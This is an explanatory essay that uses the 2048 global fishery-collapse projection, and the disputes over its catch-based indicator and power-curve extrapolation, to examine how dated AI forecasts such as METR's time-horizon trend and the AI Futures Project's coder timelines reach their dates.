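# The 2048 fishery-collapse projection and what it shows about dated AI forecasts

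## The dispute in outline and the terms it uses

In a paper published in *Science* on 3 November 2006, Boris Worm, a marine biologist at Dalhousie University in Canada, and thirteen co-authors projected that every species then fished in the sea would have collapsed by 2048. *Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services* dealt mostly with how the variety of life in the sea affects what people get from it. The date came from a short passage on the world's fisheries. Worm and his co-authors counted the fisheries whose yearly catch had fallen below a tenth of its record, found that their share had grown since 1950, and extended the curve until it reached 100%.

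Critics answered in June 2007, when *Science* ran a set of letters and technical comments. In *Biodiversity Loss in the Ocean*, Murawski, Methot and Tromble (2007), three scientists at the US National Marine Fisheries Service, objected that catches are a poor guide to how many fish are in the water. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, called the projection "fallacious" in another letter. Hölker, Beare and colleagues (2007) objected to the extrapolation itself in *Comment on "Impacts of Biodiversity loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services"*. Worm's group stood by its analysis. On 31 July 2009, Worm, Hilborn and colleagues published a joint reanalysis, *Rebuilding Global Fisheries*. They reported that fishing pressure had recently fallen in five of ten well-studied ecosystems, though 63% of the fish populations they could assess still needed rebuilding. In 2011, Branch,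 Jensen and colleagues checked catch records against estimates of living fish in *Contrasting Global Trends in Marine Fishery Status*. Researchers updated the data again in 2020, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fisheries in 2048*, a University of Washington account from the critics' side. The latest check is the June 2026 report of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which put 62.4% of stocks within biologically sustainable levels, according to MSC's *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026).

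The 2048 projection may be useful to people who judge dated AI forecasts, because some of those forecasts also extend a measured trend until it crosses a chosen level. Twenty years of criticism, reanalysis and new data are now available for judging the 2048 date. But this is a single case, famous partly because it was disputed, so it cannot show how often such dates turn out to be wrong.

### What fisheries scientists measure

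A *stock* is a population of one fished species in one area, which managers treat as a unit. Cod in the North Sea and cod along the Norwegian coast are the same species but count as two stocks. Managers base the boundaries partly on biology and genetics and partly on politics. The FAO's global catch records allow only a much cruder division, so Branch and colleagues had to treat each species, or each group of species that countries report together, as a single stock within each of 18 large sea areas. That gave them 1,938 stocks.

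The *catch* is the reported weight of fish that boats land from a stock in a year. It excludes fish that crews throw back, land illegally or don't report. Illegal and unreported fishing alone averaged about 18% of the world's catch in 2000–2003, according to an estimate cited by Worm and colleagues. Landings are still the only catch records with global coverage.

*Biomass* is the estimated weight of living fish in the stock. Scientists infer it through a *stock assessment*, which combines past catches, research surveys, and the ages and sizes of the fish. An assessment yields a history of biomass and of the exploitation rate, which is the year's catch divided by the biomass available. Only a minority of fisheries have assessments. The 234 assessed stocks that Branch and colleagues assembled supplied between 17% and 25% of the world's catch, and most came from industrial fisheries in developed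 countries. Worm's group gave this scarcity as a reason for relying on catches. In their reply to the 2007 letters, they wrote that even in the United States, half of the 903 species that fisheries managers recognise had no assessment.

The *maximum sustainable yield* is the largest catch a stock can supply year after year without shrinking. A simple model, which the biologist M. B. Schaefer applied to fisheries in 1954, shows where it comes from. If B is the biomass, K the biomass the stock would have with no fishing, and r its maximum growth rate, the stock adds

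rB(1 − B/K)

in a year, and a fleet can take that surplus without reducing the stock. Take an invented stock with K = 100,000 tonnes and r = 0.4. At 90,000 tonnes the surplus is only 3,600 tonnes, because the sea is nearly full. At 10,000 tonnes it is again 3,600, this time because there are few fish to breed. The surplus peaks at half the unfished level: 50,000 tonnes of fish yield 10,000 tonnes a year. Fisheries scientists write the biomass that gives the maximum yield as B<sub>MSY</sub>. In real stocks it varies, and Worm and colleagues put it typically 50% to 75% below the unfished level.

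The same invented stock shows how catch and biomass can diverge. Suppose the fleet once landed a record 15,000 tonnes from a biomass of 60,000 tonnes, and kept taking more than the surplus until the biomass fell to 20,000 tonnes. The government then limits the catch to 1,200 tonnes a year.

| Year | Biomass at start of year (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Catch as share of record | Biomass as share of unfished level |
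|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record catch | 60,000 | 15,000 | 100% | 60% |
| Limit, year 1 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 8% | 20% |
| Limit, year 2 | 25,200 | 1,200 | 8% | 25% |
| Limit, year 3 | 31,500 | 1,200 | 8% | 32% |
| Limit, year 4 | 39,000 | 1,200 | 8% | 39% |
| Limit, year 5 | 47,300 | 1,200 | 8% | 47% |
| Limit, year 6 | 56,100 | 1,200 | 8% | 56% |

By the sixth year the stock is larger than it needs to be for the maximum yield, but someone with only the landings would see a fishery that crashed and never recovered. Something close to this happened to canary rockfish on the US West Coast. Managers cut the allowable catch and closed large areas. Landings were extremely low from 2000 onward, but Branch and colleagues found that biomass rose substantially. The opposite error is also possible. Catches of summer flounder on the US East Coast stayed fairly constant while the biomass collapsed and then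 recovered, because for a time the fleet was taking a larger share of a smaller stock.

### Collapse, overfishing and extinction

"Collapse" has two definitions in this dispute, and much of the argument depends on the difference between them. The 2006 paper used *catch-based collapse*, in which a stock counts as collapsed in any year after its record catch when its catch is below 10% of that record. The joint reanalysis of 2009 used *biomass-based collapse*, in which a stock counts as collapsed when its biomass is below 10% of what it would be if nobody fished it. Worm and colleagues chose that level because a population that small may struggle to replace itself and may stop playing much of a part in its ecosystem. Under the catch limit, the invented stock meets the catch-based definition in all six years but never the biomass-based one.

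Scientists sometimes write the biomass cut-off as 20% of B<sub>MSY</sub> instead of 10% of the unfished level. The two are the same in Schaefer's model, where B<sub>MSY</sub> is half the unfished level. But for a stock whose B<sub>MSY</sub> is only a quarter of the unfished level, 20% of B<sub>MSY</sub> is 5% of the unfished level, which is a much stricter cut-off.

The people who used the catch-based definition regarded it as more than a stopgap. They were studying what the sea supplies to people, and they argued in their reply that catch is the right measure of food supply. That is a fair point, since the invented stock does feed fewer people while the limit lasts. But on this reading the 2048 date concerns only landings, and a reader who applies it to the number of fish left in the sea needs separate evidence that landings and fish numbers rise and fall together.

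Overfishing is less severe than collapse, and the word is used for both a rate of fishing and the state of a stock. *Overfishing* means taking fish faster than the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. A stock is *overfished* when its biomass has fallen below a set fraction of B<sub>MSY</sub>. The fraction differs between agencies; the United States and Australia use 50%. For the invented stock, the overfished threshold is 25,000 tonnes and the collapse threshold is 10,000. In the first year of the limit the stock is at 20,000 tonnes, so it is overfished but has not collapsed. Overfishing has stopped, because the fleet is taking 6% of the biomass and the rate for maximum yield is 20%.

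Extinction is much further off. Norwegian coastal cod declined so far that from 2004 the body that advises governments on North Atlantic fisheries recommended closing the fishery, yet Branch and colleagues note that the stock still held tens of millions of fish. Commercial fleets go after abundant species, and the 76 marine fish species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed as endangered or extinct in 2010 had made up 0.02% of the world's catch since 1950. A stock is also only one regional population of its species, so the zoologist John Briggs, in another of the 2007 letters, wanted Worm's group to speak of "population loss" instead of "biodiversity loss". He cited a 1999 survey that found no fish species had gone extinct in the sea in historic times. Worm's group replied that they had meant regional extinctions, which matter locally long before a species dies out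 everywhere. The confusion extended beyond newspaper readers. Hilborn closed part of his letter with "All of the fish will not be gone by 2048", which denies a stronger claim than the paper made.

### The four parts of a deadline forecast

A *deadline forecast* is a claim that something will have happened by a stated date. When the date comes from extending a trend, the forecast has four parts. The *indicator* is the measured quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. The *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the event counts as having happened. The *curve* extends the indicator's trend beyond the last observation, and the forecast date is when it reaches the threshold. The last part is the *condition* under which the curve is supposed to hold, which forecasters often leave unstated.

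Murawski and colleagues mocked the 2048 projection by making a deadline forecast of their own. They noted that the share of US stocks classed as overfished had fallen from 28% in 2004 to 26% in 2005, and that if it kept falling by two percentage points a year, no US stock would be overfished by 2018.

| Part | Worm and co-authors, 2006 | Murawski and colleagues, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Reported catches of the world's stocks | Official status of US stocks |
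| Threshold | Catch below 10% of its record, in 100% of stocks | No stock overfished |
| Curve | A rising curve through the yearly share of collapsed stocks since 1950 | A straight line through two years |
| Condition | The trend in collapses continues | The yearly improvement continues |
| Date | 2048 | 2018 |

Murawski and colleagues called their own date meaningless because it ignored differences between species, the effect of ocean conditions on breeding, and improvements in management. They thought the 2048 date had the same faults. The comparison is a little unfair, because their date rested on two data points, a far weaker basis than the half century of catches behind the 2048 date. But it shows that much the same reasoning, applied to a different indicator and region, can produce a date for universal health instead of universal collapse.

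A forecast can fail in any one of the four parts while the others are sound, and the critics of 2007 did not all criticize the same one. Murawski and colleagues mainly objected to the indicator. Hölker and colleagues objected to the curve, which ran well beyond the observations. Hilborn addressed the condition in part of his letter, writing that the United States, New Zealand, Iceland and Australia already managed their fisheries well and that the share of overfished stocks there was falling. Fewer critics objected to the threshold, although it is strict. Every stock must be collapsed at the same time, so a single well-run fishery with a steady catch in 2048 would defeat the literal claim.

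### Projection, forecast and warning

The same sentence about 2048 can be a projection, a forecast or a warning. A *projection* is a claim that the event will come by the date if the trend continues, and it leaves open whether the trend will continue. A *forecast*, in the strict sense, is an unconditional claim that the event will come by the date, so the forecaster has to judge what fishing fleets, governments and markets will do. A *warning* is an attempt to prevent the event.

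Worm's group used the date in two of these ways. In *Response to Comments on "Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services"* (2007), Worm, Barbier and colleagues described projections as "inherently uncertain" and offered theirs as a benchmark for judging whether conservation was working, which is the language of a conditional projection. In their reply to the letters, they wrote of preventing the seafood collapse "of which we warned". Their critics mostly treated the date as a forecast. Murawski and colleagues summarised the original paper as projecting that all stocks "will collapse by 2048", without mentioning any condition.

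Whether a claim is labelled a forecast, a warning or a projection determines what would count as its being wrong. If most stocks were in fair condition in 2048 because governments had cut fishing, a forecast of collapse would have failed. A warning might have succeeded, if someone could show that governments acted partly because of it. A projection would be untested, since its condition did not hold. It is fairer to settle the label first, because an author who can choose it after seeing the result can hardly be found wrong.

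Being conditional does not protect a projection from all criticism, either. If Hilborn was right about the well-managed countries, the condition that fishing would carry on as before was already false for part of the world's fisheries when the paper came out. A projection from a false premise is little use as a guide to 2048, even if the arithmetic is sound. Researchers can also test the projection before 2048 by checking whether the share of collapsed stocks followed the curve in years and regions where fishing did carry on as before.

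## How the year 2048 was calculated

The 2006 paper is four pages long, and the year 2048 appears only in a parenthesis in its conclusions. Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, examined 664 papers that cited the 2006 paper and found that only 11% mentioned the projection.

Worm and his co-authors mainly asked what the variety of marine life does for people. They began with 32 controlled experiments in which researchers had varied the number of species, or the genetic variety within a species, in small samples of marine life. Mixtures grew about 80% more than single species alone. They also compiled historical records for 12 coastal regions and estuaries, some going back a thousand years. On average, 38% of the species they tracked in these regions had declined by more than 90%, and commercial species had collapsed less often in the regions with more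 species. They found the same pattern in catch records from 64 large marine ecosystems, the ocean regions along the continental shelves that supply most of the world's catch.

The remaining evidence came from 44 marine reserves and four large areas closed to fishing. The number of species there rose by 23% on average, and boats fishing near the reserves caught about four times as much for the same effort. Hölker and colleagues objected that these areas did not represent the world's fisheries. Worm's group, replying to the 2007 letters, described the protected areas as a replicated experiment on recovery and denied proposing them as the only remedy.

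Of this evidence, only the catch records affect the date. The formula used to calculate it has one input, the number of years since 1950, and no term for the variety of species. The calculation would still have given 2048 if all 32 experiments had been wrong, so their being right doesn't make the date more reliable.

### The rule for counting a collapse

Worm's group took its definition of collapse from *Impact of Fishing on the Abundance of Marine Species*, a 2002 conference paper by the fisheries biologists Froese and Kesner-Reyes. They started from UN catch records for 1950 to 1999 and left out plants, sponges and most shellfish, because countries often include farmed harvests in the catches they report for these groups. They treated each of the remaining 932 species or groups of species as one worldwide fishery, then assigned each fishery a stage for every year by comparing that year's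 catch with the fishery's record catch.

| Stage | Timing | Catch as share of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped | Before the record year | Below 10% |
| Developing | Before the record year | 10–50% |
| Fully exploited | Any year | Above 50% |
| Overfished | After the record year | 10–50% |
| Collapsed or closed | After the record year | Below 10% |

"Overfished" here refers to catches, whereas the agencies define it by biomass. By 1999 half of the fisheries were in the last two stages. Froese and Kesner-Reyes wrote that the increase in this share was accelerating, but they did not fit a curve to it or give a year when all fisheries would be in those stages.

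They also called their classification arbitrary. When critics questioned it in 2007, Worm's group defended the 10% line with figures that Hilborn and his co-authors had published in 2003. Catches stood at 28% to 100% of the record in well-managed fisheries, 0% to 11% in depleted ones, and 14% in one that was recovering. A cut-off of 10% separates the well-managed fisheries from nearly all the depleted ones, but so would 20%, so the figures support a line somewhere in that region more than they support 10% in particular.

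Under this rule, a later catch can change how a fishery's earlier years are classified. Suppose a fishery landed a record 20,000 tonnes in 1960 and 1,500 tonnes in 1975. It counts as collapsed in 1975. But if it later lands 25,000 tonnes, 1975 comes before the new record year, and the fishery counts as "undeveloped" in 1975 instead. The rule also fails at the ends of the series. The first year, 1950, can't come after the record year, and the final year can't come before it, so Froese and Kesner-Reyes left both years off their graph.

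Worm and his co-authors kept the 10% line, extended the records to 2003 and counted each species separately in each of the 64 regions. Counting by region includes collapses that a worldwide count can miss because boats still land plenty of the species elsewhere. Froese, Stern-Pirlot and Kesner-Reyes repeated the analysis with larger sea areas in their letter *Out of new stocks in 2020* (2009), and gave this effect as one reason why their own trend was slower. They otherwise confirmed that the share of collapsed fisheries had been rising.

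The share of collapsed fisheries rose even though the number of working fisheries did not fall. In *Not all fisheries will be collapsed in 2048*, Branch (2008) applied the 2006 paper's criteria to its data and found that the number of fisheries that had not collapsed rose until 1985 and then held at about 5,600 up to 2003. If those 5,600 made up 71% of the total in 2003, about 2,300 others had collapsed. The collapsed share could rise in those years because countries kept adding fisheries to the records while others fell below the collapse threshold.

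### From 29% to 100%

In 2003, 29% of the taxa in the records were in a state of collapse. (A *taxon* is a species, or a group of species that a country reports together.) Worm and his co-authors fitted a *power curve* to the yearly shares since 1950. In a curve of this kind, the quantity grows in proportion to the elapsed time raised to a fixed power. Theirs was

y = 0.0168x<sup>1.8992</sup>

where y is the percentage of taxa collapsed and x is the number of years since 1950. With an exponent of 1 the curve would be a straight line, and with an exponent of 2 the share would grow with the square of the time. The fitted exponent is close to 2, so each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies the share by about 3.7.

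To find the date, set y to 100 and solve for x:

100 = 0.0168x<sup>1.8992</sup>

x<sup>1.8992</sup> = 100 ÷ 0.0168 ≈ 5,952

x ≈ 5,952<sup>1/1.8992</sup> ≈ 97.2

Adding 97.2 years to 1950 gives early 2047. The curve is at 99.7% for 2047 and 101.6% for 2048, so 2048 is the first whole year above 100%.

For 2003, the last year of data, x is 53 and the same formula gives 32%, but the observed share was 29%, so the projection starts slightly too high. Worm's group noticed something similar in their 2007 reply, writing that the figures for the last seven years were better than the long-term trend. They thought an optimist might take that as an early sign of improvement. The gap has little effect on the date. If the curve is scaled down to pass through 29% in 2003 and keeps its exponent, it reaches 100% in 2052.

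The acceleration matters far more. From 1950 to 2003, the collapsed share rose by an average of 0.55 percentage points a year. To go from 29% to 100% by 2048, it would have to rise by nearly 1.6 points a year, almost three times as fast. The curve reaches that average by steepening from 1.1 points a year in 2003 to about 2 points a year at the end. Part of the acceleration was already in the data by 2003, but the rest comes only from extending the curve.

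### The curve that nobody extended

The paper has a second curve, fitted to cumulative collapses, which include every taxon that has ever collapsed, even if it has since recovered. Haddock on Georges Bank, off New England, shows how this differs from the yearly count. Boats landed a record 150,362 tons there in 1965 and 12,576 tons in 2003, or 8% of the record, according to Murawski and colleagues. Worm's group replied that by their definition the stock was collapsed from 1970 to 1977 and again from 1983 to 2003, and had recovered in 2004. The yearly count therefore excludes the haddock between the two collapses, while the cumulative count includes it in every year from 1970 on.

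The fitted curve for cumulative collapses was

y = 0.0227x<sup>2.0035</sup>

For 2003, this formula gives 65%, which matches the observed figure. Solving it for 100% in the same way gives x ≈ 65.9, or about 2016. Worm and his co-authors did not extend the curve this way, and 2016 does not appear in their paper. The table compares the two curves, using values calculated from the published formulas.

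| Year | Years since 1950 | Collapsed in that year | Ever collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20 | 5% | 9% |
| 1990 | 40 | 19% | 37% |
| 2003 | 53 | 32% (observed: 29%) | 65% (observed: 65%) |
| 2016 | 66 | 48% | 100% |
| 2048 | 98 | 102% | 222% |

Together, the curves imply a strange future in which every taxon would have collapsed at least once by 2016, yet only 48% would be in collapse that year because the other 52% would have recovered. By 2048, all of the recovered fisheries would have had to collapse again, and none of the 48% could have recovered. Branch's own projection gave a similar figure, with more than half of the world's fisheries always in a recovered state. Froese, Stern-Pirlot and Kesner-Reyes could not reproduce his result. In their recount, collapses had outnumbered recoveries and new fisheries in every year since 1970. However, they used the larger sea areas, so their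 recount does not directly test his result.

The disagreement also stems from the low threshold for counting a fishery as "recovered." In the 2006 paper, a fishery recovers as soon as its catch rises back above 10% of its record, so an increase from 9% to 11% is enough. By that standard, about 36% of all taxa in 2003 had collapsed and recovered, which is more than half of the 65% that had ever collapsed. In 2002, Froese and Kesner-Reyes had used a much stricter test, which required the catch to return to above 50% of its record in less than ten years. They found that 33 of 152 collapsed fisheries, or 22%, passed.

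### What a correlation of 0.96 can support

Worm and his co-authors reported a correlation of r = 0.96 for the fit, where 1 would be a perfect match to the data and 0 no match. Squaring 0.96 gives 0.92, so the curve accounts for about 92% of the variation in the yearly shares. This close fit is good evidence that the share of catch-based collapses rose along roughly this path between 1950 and 2003.

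The correlation measures how close the curve is to the points used to fit it, and none of those points is later than 2003, so it is not evidence about the path after that year. Several curves can pass close to the same points and then separate. Jaenike (2007), in another technical comment on the paper, fitted a straight line to the last 40 years of the data. The line also fitted excellently, but it reached 100% in 2114. Neighbouring years also resemble each other, because a fishery in collapse one year is usually still in collapse the next, and almost any smooth rising curve will correlate highly with a series that rises this smoothly. The paper corrects its fits for this resemblance, which helps in judging how well the data support the curve up to 2003 but adds no data for later years.

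The projection extends 54 years of records by another 45. The share of collapsed fisheries has to rise proportionally further, from a recorded high of about 30% to 100%. Nobody had seen what happens to fishing when even half of the world's fisheries have collapsed. Prices, government policy and the fleets' choice of targets would all be different by then.

A share of fisheries cannot exceed 100%, but the formula has no such limit, and its curve passes 100% without slowing and reaches 127% in 2060. Nobody proposed using the curve past 2048, but the problem begins well before then, because the same yearly rise in the collapsed share has to come from fewer and fewer surviving fisheries. In 2003 the curve implies a net loss of about 1.7% of the surviving fisheries a year. By 2040 it implies more than 13% a year, and between 2046 and 2047 it removes 86% of those still left. The last survivors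 would probably be the better-managed or hardier stocks, but the formula requires them to collapse at the fastest rate.

The text gives no interval for the date, so a reader cannot tell whether 2040 or 2070 would have fit the data equally well. The sentence that gives 2048 in parentheses places "the global collapse of all taxa currently fished" in the middle of the century, and a 2006 VIMS press release, *Accelerating species loss threatens human well-being*, said "before 2050". Either wording suits the evidence better than a single year does, although even "mid-century" depends on the power curve being the right one to extend.

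Worm and his co-authors acknowledged weaknesses in each of their data sources, and singled out the difficulty of inferring causes from correlations in the large-scale studies. That caution applies to the paper's main argument, that losing species weakens fisheries, but not to the extrapolation, which makes no claim about causes. Worm and colleagues added the caveat about projections only in their 2007 response.

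Worm and his co-authors were clearer that the outcome was avoidable. Their abstract ends by describing the trends as "still reversible", a judgement based largely on the reserves and closures where species and catches had come back. Years later, Worm told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the projection was a scenario that would hold "if, and only if" the trend were allowed to continue for another 50 years, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

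## How AI forecasts arrive at a date

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, arrived at a date much as Worm's group arrived at 2048. Its researchers measured the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete, based on how long the tasks would take a person. They fitted a curve to six years of results and extended it to the point where the tasks would take a person a month. Other forecasters start from METR's measurements but choose a different threshold or add assumptions about how far AI will speed up its own development. The forecast that AI companies will run out of text for training uses one curve for supply and another for demand. Some dates come mainly from a forecaster's judgement and have no curve to examine.

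### Timing people and testing models

METR's indicator is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, used as a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't need two hours for the work, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

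Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Most of the tasks came from two existing collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, all very short, so that they could also measure models from before 2023.

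To find out how long each task takes, the researchers paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it. The professionals averaged about five years of experience and made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. Failed attempts don't count, although only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks the researchers had no timings and estimated the length themselves.

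They then gave the same tasks to AI models released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times per task, with software that let the models run commands and use tools. They scored each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark was a level that the human professionals had reached or aimed for.

The next step turns a model's successes and failures into one number. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

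p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

The fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A modelling note by METR (2026) gives the formula for other success rates. For 80%, the horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

A hypothetical model with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86 would have a 77% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

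A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and METR's tasks are mostly self-contained programming problems that a computer can score.

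Under the formula, multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty, whatever the starting time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

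### A date for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues at METR plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the *doubling time*, the time the horizon takes to double. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings. They chose an exponential because it fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date.

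"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" sets its threshold at a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. It argues that new employees begin to be worth their pay after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn its way around a company as they do. It also cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to beat most experts given a month for any task could write large applications and make scientific discoveries. The paper acknowledges that a one-month horizon on software tasks alone is a narrower achievement.

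The fitted line reaches 167 hours in mid-2029. The 80% interval is about two years wide, but the paper gives its end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. Starting from o3's 110 minutes gives an earlier date because o3 was already above the line. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 6.5 doublings, which at 207 days each would end in December 2028.

If progress follows the trend of 2024 and 2025 alone, the month-long horizon arrives about two and a half years sooner, according to METR's announcement of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this shorter trend because only seven leading models came out in that period. But the choice between the two trends moves the date by more than the width of the interval.

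The interval covers only measurement noise. For each source of error, such as the limited number of tasks or the choice of models, the researchers altered their data at random 10,000 times and recorded how far the date moved. They left out the possibility that the trend will change and the possibility that test results don't carry over to real work, and they wrote that these two account for most of their uncertainty. The paper gives much more information about its error than the 2006 fisheries paper, which gave no interval for 2048, but neither paper measures the largest part of its error.

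An exponential curve also makes the date less sensitive to errors in the level of the indicator. Scaling the fisheries curve down by about a tenth delays its date by four years. With a doubling time of 207 days, scaling every METR horizon down by a tenth delays the date by about a month. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, or slightly under two years. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human timings affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by about eight months. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more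 skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

### METR's figures in 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of its measurements with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 to 131 days. The new set had more long tasks, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31.

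In March METR corrected a mistake in the logistic fit, which had included a penalty that kept it from finding the values of h and β that best matched the data. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the best models could do most of the tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

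The shortage of hard tasks had already made individual estimates very uncertain. In March Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of about 3.6 doublings. Uncertainty of that size matters far more than a tenth either way. Even if the horizon doubles every four months, dates calculated from the two ends of the interval are more than a year apart.

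Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), using figures from a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is now about a working week and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

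Those two numbers are enough for a rough date. If H is the horizon today, M the threshold and T the doubling time, the wait is

T × log<sub>2</sub>(M/H)

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026. The month-long threshold of 167 hours is about 4.2 times as long, so the horizon must double log<sub>2</sub>(167 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.06 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 7.4 months, until early July 2027. The table also includes a threshold of one working year (2,000 hours) and the dates for the slower doubling time that METR found for the whole period since 2019.

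| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month (167 hours) | 2.06 | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 5.64 | July 2028 | December 2029 |

The two doubling times give dates five or six months apart for the nearer threshold and nearly a year and a half apart for the farther one, because each extra doubling adds the same amount to the gap. The date also depends on the success rate required. If 80% horizons remain a fifth as long as 50% ones, completing month-long tasks 80% of the time requires another 2.3 doublings. Under the faster trend, that moves the date from July 2027 to about March 2028.

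*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to the same two thresholds and to a working day and a working week. Following METR's warning, it leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours. It describes its dates as an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues" and states that condition alongside them, whereas Worm's group fully explained the condition on its projection only after critics objected.

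### From a time horizon to a superhuman coder

A month-long horizon is a test result. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's trend to predict when something with larger consequences would happen. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the group responded to the criticism that it relied too much on extending trend lines by writing that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

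The group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, in April 2025. Its timing was based on an estimate of when the leading AI company would have a *superhuman coder*. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper. The forecasters used two methods to estimate the date.

In the first method, which they called time-horizon extension, the forecasters chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and estimated how long AI would take to reach it from the horizon of current models. They based this estimate on a doubling time and a probability that growth would be *superexponential*, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. They then shortened the estimate to allow for AI systems speeding up AI research. METR's calculation uses one curve and a fixed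 threshold, whereas this method uses a range of curves and a threshold that the forecasters had to judge, since nobody has observed how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with an estimate of when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour research problems. The forecasters then added time for each remaining gap between doing well on such a test and doing the job. Real engineers, for example, work in very large bodies of code, often without a score to measure their progress. Only the first stage resembles the 2048 calculation. Most of the gaps have no series of past data, so the forecasters estimated how long each would take to close.

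The forecasts covered a wide range of dates. With the second method, Eli Lifland's median was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2025 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2044. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch, using the same method, had a combined median of 2032. Lifland's overall judgement, which also allowed for things outside the models, such as events that slow AI companies down, was 2030, two years later than his model's median. The scenario's title does not show this spread. A later note on the forecast gave still longer timelines for one author, with a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by 2027.

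Around the end of 2025 the group replaced these methods with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts a different event, the arrival of the *automated coder*. This is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. In this model the horizon grows with *effective compute*, a quantity that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The model uses METR's data to set the amount of effective compute at which the automated coder arrives, and simulates how quickly companies reach that amount.

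*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the reasons were new measurements, including METR's January revision and the horizons of three new models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, the lower threshold by itself brings the date forward by more than six months. Revising the threshold is reasonable, but the revision rests on a judgment of how good a model is, and the data on METR's chart don't settle what the threshold should be.

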